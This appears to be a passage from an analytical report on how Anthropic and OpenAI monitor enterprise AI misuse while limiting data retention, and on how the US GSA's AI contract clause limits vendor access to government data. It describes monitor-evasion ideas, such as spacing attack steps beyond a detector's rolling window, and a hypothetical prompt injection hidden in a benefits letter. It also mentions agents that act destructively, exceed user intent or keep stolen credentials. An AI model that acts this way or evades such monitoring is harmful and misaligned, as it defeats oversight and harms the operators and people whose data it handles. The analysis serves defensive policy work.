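Many regulated organisations have promised their clients, or have a legal duty, to control who sees certain information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* draws on talks with more than 100 customers in finance, health care, law and other industries. If a vendor starts to store these organisations' data, they may have to notify all their own customers, amend contracts and meet internal rules for storage and auditing. Their rules may also restrict who can read privileged legal papers, non-public information or reports on drug safety. A law firm's own staff have the training and clearance to read privileged papers, and a reviewer at an AI company usually does not. Help Net Security concludes that these customers objected to who would review their data rather than to review itself. That may be true of the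 large companies Anthropic consulted, but Anthropic noted that they were self-selected, so other customers may have different views.

iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* goes further and describes the ability to opt out of retention as a requirement for regulated industries. As a statement about the law, that is too broad. OpenAI lets health care customers that have signed its special agreement send patient data through eligible interfaces even when it retains the data. Some hospitals will still refuse, because they have promised patients more than the law demands or because they don't want another copy to exist.

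The risk of theft grows with the retention window. If the bank from the earlier example handles 20,000 messages a day, a vendor with a 30-day window holds about 600,000 customer messages at any time, together with the answers.

Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In 2025, in the copyright suit that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The affected users had no part in the lawsuit. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never had their data. For a law firm, this is probably the strongest argument for zero retention, because a court can order a vendor to keep any copy it has, even if the contract promises deletion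 after 30 days.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) also raises the possibility of government access. It notes that Anthropic's 30-day retention period matches a period in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release. The order concerns models, not customers' prompts, so the match is weak evidence of a connection. Government access is still a concern because a government can request any text that a vendor holds.

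### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic announced on 9 June 2026 that it would keep all prompts to and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. The rule covered Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable's underlying model but has fewer safeguards and goes only to approved partners. It applied whether customers bought the models from Anthropic or through a cloud company, and it overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already stored their conversations. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both models as subject to the policy.

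Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies retention by citing best-of-N jailbreaking, state espionage and data extortion as threats that classifiers can detect only by examining many requests together. The launch announcement added that stored text would help reduce false alarms. Anthropic later also cited stolen customer credentials and agents that act destructively without being told to.

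These last two reasons matter most for judging the rule. Companies with zero data retention have gone through an approval process, and few are likely to be fronts for spies. Misuse in their accounts will more often come from a thief with a stolen key, a dishonest employee or an out-of-control agent. In each case the company is likely to be a victim, so it has good reason to want the monitoring if it can accept the conditions.

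Anthropic has committed to using the text only for safety and not for training models. By default, no employee can read it. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled procedure, for instance after an automatic system has flagged a conversation, and a tamper-proof log records each time they look. The company deletes the text after 30 days unless the conversation was flagged or the law requires the company to keep it longer. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* puts the limit for flagged data at two years, and a classifier set to err on the side of caution will flag some innocent work.

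Customers could avoid the rule by using older models. A company could also limit retention to one workspace, a separate area of its account, and keep zero retention in the others. A bank could use Fable 5 for public documents, for example, and an older model for customers' letters. The choice was less clear when the bank used the model through a supplier, because the supplier might switch to Fable 5 before the bank had assessed it. Forrester advised customers to cover this in their contracts.

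Some organisations restricted or declined use of Fable 5 because of its retention terms. Microsoft reportedly told employees that its lawyers were evaluating the terms, which in effect restricted internal use of the model during the review, according to CX Today. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions. The DeepLearning.AI article states that many businesses made the same decision, but it gives no figures. In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

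At the start of September, Anthropic partly relented and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1, and later 5.2, with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. The live classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, for example in response to misuse. The exemption is meant to last only until these customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the 30-day requirement but lets customers store the text in their own cloud accounts. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic began releasing an early version of the system on 23 November.

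If Anthropic is right about what single-request checks miss, the exempted accounts have been harder to protect since September. They include companies whose keys are especially valuable to thieves. Anthropic evidently judged this risk less serious than losing them as customers or leaving them on weaker models.

### OpenAI keeps zero retention, with conditions

OpenAI took the opposite position on 19 August 2026. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promises eligible API customers that it will not retain their prompts or outputs, even when they use its most capable models. It also says that required retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or with their commitments to the people they serve.

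The two companies see the threat in nearly the same way. OpenAI accepts that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. An administrator could ask either question, but together they may suggest an attack. OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for such patterns in text the customer controls and sends OpenAI only a safety signal.

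OpenAI's promise is also less firm than its announcement suggests. In its API documentation, the company reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, after notifying them in writing. It can then store those customers' text in encrypted form on its own systems, with no human review unless the law requires it. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also let staff read text that its classifiers flag.

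Anthropic started with a general rule and added exemptions, while OpenAI exempted customers generally but kept the power to withdraw the exemption. Under its terms, OpenAI stores less text from customers nobody suspects than Anthropic does. However, it has to suspect an account before it starts storing the text that might have raised the suspicion. If a thief has been using a hospital's key for three weeks by then, OpenAI can record the thief's later prompts, but the earlier ones will exist only if the hospital kept them.

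## Monitoring with records kept by the customer

If the hospital does keep its prompts, the vendor's software can look for the thief in the hospital's own records. OpenAI previewed a system based on this idea, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced another, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. In both, the vendor's software compares requests over time while the customer controls the stored text, and the vendor's staff learn only that something looked suspicious. The customer is whoever has the account with the vendor, which is usually the operator but in the bank's case could be the integrator.

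### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced a system with three optional parts. A customer can store the records in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, encrypt them with its own keys, and choose fully automated review, which keeps Anthropic's staff from reading the text. Anthropic charges nothing for the system and promises that using it does not change the model's behaviour or price, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and transferring the records.

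The public beta opened on 23 November with storage in Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. Suppose the bank uses Fable 5.2 through the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for software developers, and connects its own storage to the account. When a message arrives, the live classifiers check it and the model answers as before. Anthropic's systems then send an encrypted record to the bank's storage and delete their temporary copy. Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls these records "Sealed Safety Data". They can include the prompt, the output and the model's reasoning, and the bank's staff cannot read them directly, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

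Monitoring software then scans the stored records, which Metz says happens occasionally and takes 15 minutes. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

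If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" containing the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The bank's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API and feed it into the system that gathers its other security alerts. The team then examines the transcripts and, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, has seven calendar days to report back to Anthropic.

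Anthropic's September announcement mentioned only alerts to the customer. By November, Metz reported that Anthropic would also receive an alert, but without access to the related data. With human review turned off, Anthropic's staff therefore can't read the text, but they still know that the bank has an open case. On Amazon Bedrock and deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the text stays in its environment.

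The system covers requests through Anthropic's main interface for sending messages to a model, but not uploaded files, the containers in which Claude runs code, or the sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. Abdullahi adds that it excludes workspaces set up for US health privacy law, so a hospital that uses one cannot adopt the system there yet.

Customers can also lose the protection by accident. Anthropic's interface rejects new batch jobs from accounts on the system, but Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the interface to block other excluded features. If one of the bank's developers uploads a customer file, the upload may succeed, and Anthropic will keep the file under its ordinary terms. Recent versions of Claude's web search tool are also excluded by default because they run code, and a developer has to change a setting for the protection to cover them.

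Customers who hold their own keys can't use structured outputs with Anthropic's most capable models. This feature forces the model's answer into a fixed format. The bank's payment agent would probably use it, since the integrator's software has to extract a sum and an account number from each answer. On the Enterprise plan, these customers also lose the audit-log export described earlier.

Customers must keep the records for 30 days, but the software analyzes a "rolling window" of them. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic did not disclose the window's length in September. If it is three days, an attacker could wait four days between steps so that the software never compares them, even though the bank would still have all the evidence in storage.

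### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI described two places to keep the text. With zero data retention, it stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. In August OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In both versions, automated systems search related interactions for misuse, such as repeated attempts to get past the safeguards, and for agents that are out of control, such as those that continue after a user has told them to stop.

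When these systems find something, OpenAI receives a safety signal with the category and severity of the activity, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff do not see the content, except for images of possible child abuse, which OpenAI must report by law. The customer can investigate in its own systems, and can choose to share the relevant text with OpenAI to appeal or to explain that the work was legitimate.

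This privacy promise is weakest when a customer appeals. Suppose a law firm uses the model to study how someone broke into a client's server, and the automated systems flag a severe cyberattack. The proof that the work was legitimate is in privileged documents. If OpenAI restricts the account, the firm has to either persuade OpenAI with a general description or hand over the text that it chose zero data retention to protect. OpenAI's announcement includes no deadline for a customer's reply and no commitment to warn customers before enforcement.

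| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Customer, in its own cloud account | Customer, or OpenAI in the version under development in August |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer |
| Who runs the detection | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google-managed deployments | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Who learns of an alert | Customer; Anthropic, without the text | Customer; OpenAI, by category and severity |
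| Who investigates | Customer, which reports back to Anthropic | Customer, which may share text with OpenAI |

The two vendors' positions were further apart in the summer. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), published a week before Anthropic's announcement, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case records and the vendor to keep the alert. Anthropic has since adopted much the same division of work for customers on its new system. The main remaining difference is that Anthropic expects a report on each case, whereas OpenAI lets the customer decide whether to send anything.

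### What outsiders can check

OpenAI promised to publish a technical paper on Private Safety Processing in September. The rollout started that month, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the paper by early December. More is public about Anthropic's system, because customers need instructions to set it up. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated it before the beta.

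None of this is an independent assessment. Stripe also supplied a favourable statement for Anthropic's September announcement, as did several other companies that had helped with the design. In early September *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that neither vendor had published an independent audit or the criteria its software uses to judge an activity unsafe, and no audit appears to have followed. Neither announcement gave a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The systems probably catch some attacks that single-request checks miss, since they have more to compare, but there is no public evidence of how many.

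The DeepLearning.AI article also distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see the text from a promise that the vendor's systems cannot. To scan the records, the vendor's software has to decrypt them, wherever they are. Customer-managed keys give the operator some control over this. Anthropic says that the customer's own cloud audit log records each time Anthropic uses the customer's key. The bank could therefore see that the software opened its records at 02:10, and it could withdraw the key, which would also end the monitoring. The log would not show what the software did with the text after decrypting it.

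### The alert queue

The transfer of alert review from vendor to customer is documented for both systems because it is part of their design. Help Net Security wrote in September that a regulated firm must now staff its own alert queue. Gogia made a similar point about OpenAI, arguing that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation instead of removing it.

Anthropic's Safety Case contains only the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, and the sealed records are not directly readable. Unless Anthropic supplies a way to open them, the bank needs its own readable copy of the prompts, with matching identifiers, to investigate them. OpenAI likewise expects customers to use the information in their own systems, and Gogia warns that its system is not a forensic record for the customer. An operator that chose zero data retention and never stored its own prompts could thus receive an alert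 with nothing to investigate. This is an inference from the two designs, but an operator can test it before launch by asking the vendor for a sample alert and trying to find the conversation behind it.

The banks justify taking on the work with the clearance argument from the previous section. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped define when a person may look at the records and what automated review may see. Wells Fargo said of the result, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

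Another good argument for the banks' view is that an investigator often has to find out whether someone had permission, and the operator can do that more easily than the vendor. If a Safety Case reports an attempt to break into a payments database, the bank's security team can phone the colleague whose name is on the account and learn that it was an authorised test. A reviewer at Anthropic could still be unsure after reading the whole transcript.

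The vendor's reviewers are better at recognising new kinds of attack because they see far more of them than a single bank does. If the queue moves to a large bank, the people making each decision therefore probably have better information and more authority but somewhat less expertise. Whether the move also increases review capacity depends on how many people the bank assigns.

Response time is a weaker point. Anthropic's limit for an answer is seven calendar days, but a hijacked payment agent can do its damage in minutes, so a bank that treats the limit as its target for containment will be far too slow. The limit also includes holidays, so a case that arrives on Thursday 24 December is due on 31 December, when the few people who understand the agent may be away.

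### Insiders and attacks on several companies

If an employee of the customer misuses the model, the alert goes to their employer. This usually helps because the employer can suspend the employee and secure the affected systems the same day. It fails if the employee belongs to the security team that receives the alerts, or if managers ordered the misuse. With records on Anthropic's servers, an approved reviewer could read the flagged text and reach an independent conclusion. Under the new system, Anthropic can see that a case exists and that the customer has closed it, but has to trust the customer's explanation.

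No customer is publicly known to have hidden misuse in this way, so the risk is inferred. It is probably small for approved enterprise customers, who are more often the victims of misuse than the ones responsible for it. An operator can reduce it further by sending alerts to two departments and giving control of the storage to people who do not use the model, since a dishonest administrator might otherwise delete the records.

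Attacks spread over several customers are harder to deal with. The host in the earlier example could spot the doctored bill because it held the prompts of all forty banks. If each bank keeps its own records, software that scans one store at a time cannot compare prompts across banks. The vendor had much the same problem when the invented campaign moved to ten unlinked accounts.

The extent of this loss in practice is uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI both want to catch misuse that spans accounts, but neither has explained whether its software compares different customers' records. Both receive alerts from all their customers. If twelve banks report the same category of attack on one morning, either company could notice and warn its other customers, but only if each bank's records contained enough evidence to trigger an alert on their own.

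The software could also send the vendor a fingerprint of a suspicious sentence, a short code from which nobody could practically reconstruct it. The vendor could match identical fingerprints from different banks without reading any customer's text. Criminals could defeat simple fingerprints by rewording the sentence for each bank, and fingerprints that still matched after rewording would reveal more about the text. Neither company has announced such a feature, and OpenAI's signal could not carry a fingerprint because it contains only a category and a severity.

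An operator that reaches the model through an integrator may not hear of an alert. If the integrator has the account, it also has the storage, the keys and the Safety Case. A bank in this position would learn of an attack on its agent only if the integrator chose to tell it or a contract required it to. Anthropic is working to support products that other companies build on Claude for eligible customers, which may eventually let alerts go straight to the operator. Until then, a bank could ask the integrator, before signing, to share alerts about its agent and the matching prompts.

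### Operators without a security team

A credit union with 60 employees and one IT manager would gain little from its own alert queue. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes more than four full-time jobs, even if an alert arrives only once a month. A vendor can spread that cost over thousands of customers. The credit union could hire an outside security company to watch the queue, but that company would need access to members' messages to investigate alerts. The credit union would then have to approve a new data vendor, a burden that large customers asked Anthropic to spare them.

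Small operators may not have this option. Anthropic decides who is eligible, and completing the request form on its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page does not guarantee access. The system was built to the requirements of more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider systemically important to the world economy, so it assumes that the customer has a security department.

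Anthropic's ordinary 30-day storage may provide better monitoring for the credit union, because Anthropic's reviewers can follow up the alerts. With this storage, eligible organisations can also add customer-managed keys and an access log. That would be a reasonable compromise for a small operator that qualifies and has no one to investigate alerts, though its members' messages would be on Anthropic's servers.

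The new systems also carry risks for large operators. "Zero data retention" now refers only to what the vendor keeps. A bank that previously had no stored prompts will have 30 days of them in its own cloud account, where a thief may find them. A court could order the bank to produce them, and it is unclear whether someone suing the AI company could also obtain them. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither vendor has addressed that question.

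### What confidential computing could add

In the monitoring systems announced so far, the vendor's software still decrypts the text, and customers have to trust the vendor's account of what the software does next. Confidential computing could let customers check part of that account. *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes a general move from promises not to look at data towards systems in which the vendor cannot see it, but that is too generous to the monitoring systems announced so far.

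Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or sent over a network. To process the data, a computer has to decrypt it in memory, where someone who administers the machine may be able to read it. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that confidential computing uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the processor protects even from an administrator with full control of the server. Through remote attestation, the hardware also produces a signed statement of which program is running inside. The customer's key service can check that statement before it releases a key.

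In monitoring, this would let the bank release its key only to one specific version of the detection program. If an auditor had confirmed that this version outputs only a category and a severity, the bank would have technical grounds to believe that no text left the environment. The bank would still have to trust the auditor and the maker of the processor.

OpenAI has begun to use confidential computing to run models. On 25 November it started testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that their prompts and responses remain encrypted outside isolated hardware whose security others can verify. OpenAI sells Private Inference and Private Safety Processing as parts of one package, but its August announcement did not mention confidential computing for monitoring. If OpenAI cannot see prompts while a model answers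 them, its live classifiers will presumably have to run inside the isolated hardware too.

The closest thing to a description of the combination is *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for USENIX, a computing association, by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team responsible for this technology. Tetali argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to data, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because each new version of the detection program produces a different attestation, so customers or their auditors would have to approve it before releasing their keys. A vendor that discovers a new attack wants its updated detector running everywhere within a day. If customers approve updates automatically, the check gives them little protection, but if they take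 two weeks over each one, attackers have two weeks in which the old detector is still running.

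## Government contracts that keep vendor staff away from data

Banks and other large companies negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI over who could read their prompts, while the US government has tried to settle the question with a standard contract clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main civilian purchasing agency, runs contracts through which other agencies buy software. In 2026 it wrote three versions of clause 552.239-7001, on safeguarding government data in AI systems, and each gives vendor staff a different degree of access.

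Suppose a federal benefits office uses a GSA contract to buy an AI agent that reads claimants' letters, looks up their files and drafts replies. The integrator that sells the agent is the "contractor" in the clause. A cloud company hosts the agent, and a separate developer trained the model. One letter contains a hidden instruction for any software that reads it to add another claimant's home address to the reply. The wording of the clause affects who can discover the attack and how soon.

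### The March draft and "eyes off"

GSA's March draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required "eyes off" data handling. Vendor staff could review government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The vendor had to log and justify each instance and make the log visible to the government. For example, an engineer at the integrator could have opened a claimant's letter to trace a fault, and a benefits office could have seen that this happened and why.

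The draft defined government data broadly, to include prompts, outputs, metadata and logs. The government owned all of it, and the vendor could use it only to perform the contract, to provide support and maintenance under it, or for another purpose that the contracting officer (the official who manages the purchase) had approved in writing. The vendor had to delete all of it when the contract ended. The definition excluded technical measurements such as processing times if they contained no government data and no "government usage context", which the draft did not define.

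The draft also restricted what a vendor could do about misuse. The system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, although the vendor did not have to retrain the model. The vendor could therefore probably keep refusals that the model had learned in training, but probably could not use a separate classifier to block lawful requests under its usage policy.

### The June draft's controls

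On 17 June, GSA published a revised draft narrowed to large language models, the kind of AI that writes text. According to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026), the new draft replaced the general eyes-off standard with specific controls that prevent human access during normal operations.

In the benefits office's case, the software would read the letter and draft the reply, and nobody at the vendor would review either. Access controls and encryption would keep the vendor's staff from reading the text. Engineers could still monitor the system's health, such as its error rate, as long as their tools did not expose government data. An audit log would record activity without displaying the text. For example, it might show that the agent opened a letter at 10:14, opened two claimants' files in the same minute, and saved a draft at 10:15.

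Those entries are a good clue, because a reply to one claimant rarely requires two files. The vendor's staff could notice the oddity but could not read the letter to find the cause, whereas the benefits office has the letter and could. In this case the controls prevent the vendor from explaining a fault, but the operator still can, provided it keeps its own content records and someone checks the log. The controls work less well when the log looks normal, for example if the hidden line told the agent to give the claimant a wrong deadline.

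The June draft also allowed storage and processing of government data only when reasonably necessary to perform the contract. A vendor that keeps prompts to search them for misuse across requests, as Anthropic does with its most capable models, would have had to argue that the search was part of performing the contract.

### The final clause

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it is a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing rules that applies without formal rulemaking until GSA withdraws or codifies it. The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it. It excludes tools that a contractor uses only for its own office work.

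| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by vendor staff | Only where strictly necessary, with a log the government can see | Technical controls prevent it in normal operations | Hosting, support, security and maintenance providers, as far as necessary |
| Logs and metadata | Government data | Government data | Outside the definition of "Data Outputs" |
| 72-hour incident notice | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Any incident affecting a company that handles government data | Incidents affecting the model that may also affect government data |
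| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the system | Separate clauses for four roles | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |

Some of the June controls clearly survive. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) lists encrypted transmission and audit logging among the procedures contractors must set up. Encrypted transmission alone is weaker than the June draft's requirement for unreadable text, because an administrator could still read the data after it arrives.

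It is less certain that the clause still requires vendors to process data without any human review. FedScoop reports that companies providing hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, which would be hard to reconcile with a complete ban on human access. The eyes-off rule now most likely allows human access when necessary, which is much closer to the March draft than to the June one.

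Limits on location also affect who can see government data. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, this data generally has to be stored and accessed on agreed premises or in services authorised by FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. A vendor's reviewer would need the contracting officer's written consent to read flagged prompts from an ordinary office.

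### Whether vendors may screen government prompts

The permission for security providers gives a vendor a reasonable basis for some misuse screening, but how far it extends depends on the misuse.

If a thief steals the benefits office's API key and uses it to write malware, screening protects the government's own account. Software that looks for the thief is clearly doing security work, and a person who follows up an alert can justify it by citing a suspected incident. But when an official uses the model for something lawful that the vendor's usage policy forbids, the government has suffered no security failure, and it is hard to see why the vendor would need to read the official's prompts to perform the contract. The vendor's ordinary terms of service would not justify access where they conflict with the clause, because the clause overrides a contractor's commercial agreements, according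 to the legal analysis on Mondaq (2026).

Storage for screening falls between these cases. A vendor could argue that it needs 30-day storage to catch thieves, and the agency could point to newer systems that leave the records with the customer. Both arguments are plausible, so an agency would do better to specify in its order what the vendor's software may scan, how long the records are kept and who receives an alert. The March draft at least explicitly allowed for this with the contracting officer's written approval.

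The clause also requires the vendor to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data, though not necessarily on separate computers. Under the June draft, continued compliance with the system's FedRAMP authorisation was enough. But a vendor would be comparing text across that boundary if it searched for the same hidden sentence in letters to the benefits office and in a bank's customer messages, so a cautious vendor may decide not to run such a search.

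### Who owns the logs

The March and June drafts counted logs as government data, and companies objected. The final clause excludes metadata and logs from "Data Outputs", one of the two categories of government data.

The change probably helps vendors with their own monitoring. The March draft barred a vendor from using government data, including logs, to improve its system for other customers. If attackers had probed the benefits office's agent with a burst of failed logins, the vendor could have stopped the attack but would have taken a legal risk by using those log entries to tune an alarm for other customers. It would also have had to delete the entries when the contract ended. The vendor can now keep the entries and learn from them.

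This weakens the agency's rights. The agency no longer owns the logs, so the clause's rules on exporting and deleting government data may not cover them.

A log can also reveal a lot without containing any prompts. If the government's sanctions office triples its use of an AI system in one week, an outsider who sees the figures may guess that new sanctions are coming. An article in Lawfare argued that AI systems expose the work itself through the questions people ask, the drafts they abandon and their patterns of use. It criticised GSA for letting "government usage context" decide what the clause protected without defining the term. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University proposed a test at a GSA listening session in July, and the final definition closely resembles it. A record qualifies if it exists because the government used the model and, alone or combined with other records,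 reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its nonpublic activities.

The March draft excluded technical data only if it was free of usage context. If the final exclusion for logs carries the same condition, the sanctions office's usage figures remain government data while a server's error log does not. The vendor then has to separate the two, which is difficult when the test includes what someone could infer from many records together, because a line that is harmless alone may be revealing in a set of 10,000.

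### An audit trail by programming interface

In exchange for the logs, the agency gets specified records of the system's activity. According to MeriTalk, a system that retrieves documents, reasons in steps or acts as an agent must provide a summary of the steps it records, together with an administrative audit trail, through a documented API. The summary must also appear in the system's user interface, if it has one.

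An API is an improvement on the emailed exports described earlier. The benefits office's security software could collect new entries every few minutes and raise an alarm whenever the agent opens two claimants' files for one letter. This would improve the office's coverage and response time without anyone at the vendor reading the entries.

The March draft required the summary to contain more, including decisions to route a request to a particular model, the reasons for them, and links to the sources the system had used. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, opposed the similar duty in the June draft in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that a company that resells someone else's model cannot compel the model's supplier to disclose intermediate steps. In response, GSA limited the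 duty to steps that the system records and excluded explanations of the model's internal reasoning.

This makes the duty achievable, but it also allows a system with sparse records to comply with a sparse summary. The benefits office can test the trail before relying on it by sending itself a doctored letter and checking whether the second file appears, as outside researchers did with Microsoft's logs.

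The government may also run automated assessments of the model and suspend its use at any time. Both provisions help the office test the system without the vendor's staff, so it could try the doctored letter again whenever the model changes. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that the contractor must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. But the contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens safeguards or makes outputs less truthful, so an agent could answer letters for a week before the office knew that it had become easier to trick.

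### Fewer incident notices

All three versions give the contractor 72 hours to report an incident. They differ in what counts, and the final clause counts the least.

The June draft would have required a notice for any incident affecting a company that handles government data. If criminals had encrypted the integrator's payroll computers, the benefits office would have heard about it even though its letters were safe. Under the final clause, the incident must affect a model used in the contract and potentially the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, so the office may hear nothing about the payroll attack. The office then loses an early warning, because a criminal inside the payroll network may be moving toward the network that runs the agent. It also avoids notices that require no action and would take staff time away from serious ones. The narrower trigger seems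 defensible for an office with a small security team, but an agency with more sensitive data might want to write the wider one into its own order.

The contractor must send daily updates until it has resolved the incident. For systems with FedRAMP authorisation, reports already made under FedRAMP or other federal cybersecurity rules satisfy the reporting requirement if they contain substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives them at the same time. Responders can therefore write one report instead of two while still containing the attack. The June draft did not include this provision.

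The contractor must also notify the contracting officer of any material violation of the clause within 72 hours of actually knowing about it. If a vendor employee looks at government data without authorisation, the contractor might have to report it even if no outsider was involved.

The vendor must keep evidence for 90 days after an incident. The March draft counted the 90 days from the incident itself. Under that draft, if a claimant complained on day 70 that a stranger had written to their home address, investigators would have 20 days left to copy the logs. The duty also does not cover anything the vendor deleted before it knew of the incident.

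### Duties for companies that cannot see the data

The contractors' strongest objection was that GSA was assigning duties to the wrong companies. The March draft made the contractor responsible for every company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the system. The June draft divided suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, with a separate flow-down clause for each. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the June draft still left contractors responsible for AI suppliers that had no contract with the government and might not know they were supporting a federal contract.

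*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports industry reactions to the clause. The chip company Nvidia pointed out that the publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never receive government data. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for a model it does not control and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. BSA, a software industry group, objected to the scope of the proposal, which could cover the systems used to monitor a model as well as the model itself.

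The coalition's comments addressed the central requirement of the eyes-off rule. It wrote that contractors cannot "prevent commercial providers from conducting human content review". An integrator that rents a model on standard terms may have no power to turn off the developer's misuse reviewers, so its only option may be to choose a supplier that agrees to do so.

GSA adopted much of the argument about flow-down. Duties now pass to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor AI, and only to the extent that they handle government data. The contractor must use its best efforts to vet these subcontractors. But GSA did not exempt commercial providers that insist on reading prompts. If such a provider handles government data, the duties apply to it, and the contractor may have to find another provider.

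Monitoring loses little when a company that cannot see the data has no duty to report on it, but the new test does leave a gap. A developer whose model runs on someone else's cloud service, such as AWS's Bedrock, may have no access to the benefits office's letters and so no duties under the clause. Yet it may also be the first to learn, from other customers, that a certain kind of hidden line fools its model. Legal 500 warns that an integrator may depend on its model provider for news of incidents and changes, and advises writing the reporting duties into supplier agreements.

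Companies had less success with timing. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked for a phased introduction, but the clause took effect 21 days after GSA issued it. It applies to new solicitations from that date, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

Civil-liberties groups focused instead on what content the government would look for when it tested a model. Earlier drafts required vendors to follow "unbiased AI principles", which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups criticised in a joint letter. GSA cut the list of principles and now asks for reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, but it kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes the foundation's legal director, Corynne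 McSherry, who finds the phrase vague and worries that officials could use it to reject vendors over content they dislike. The Center's Quinn Anex-Ries thinks the shorter text leaves less room for that. These concerns suggest that an agency can use its power to monitor a vendor's model for purposes other than security.

### AI on classified networks

Military use of AI also depends on the Pentagon's own agreements with vendors. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes a dispute that reportedly began when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes" without restriction. The government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA's March draft similarly required a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", but the June draft narrowed the licence to the purposes set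 out in each contract.

The phrase "all lawful purposes" defines what the Pentagon may do with a model but not who may monitor its use. A vendor can enforce limits on how its model is used only if it, or someone it trusts, can detect violations.

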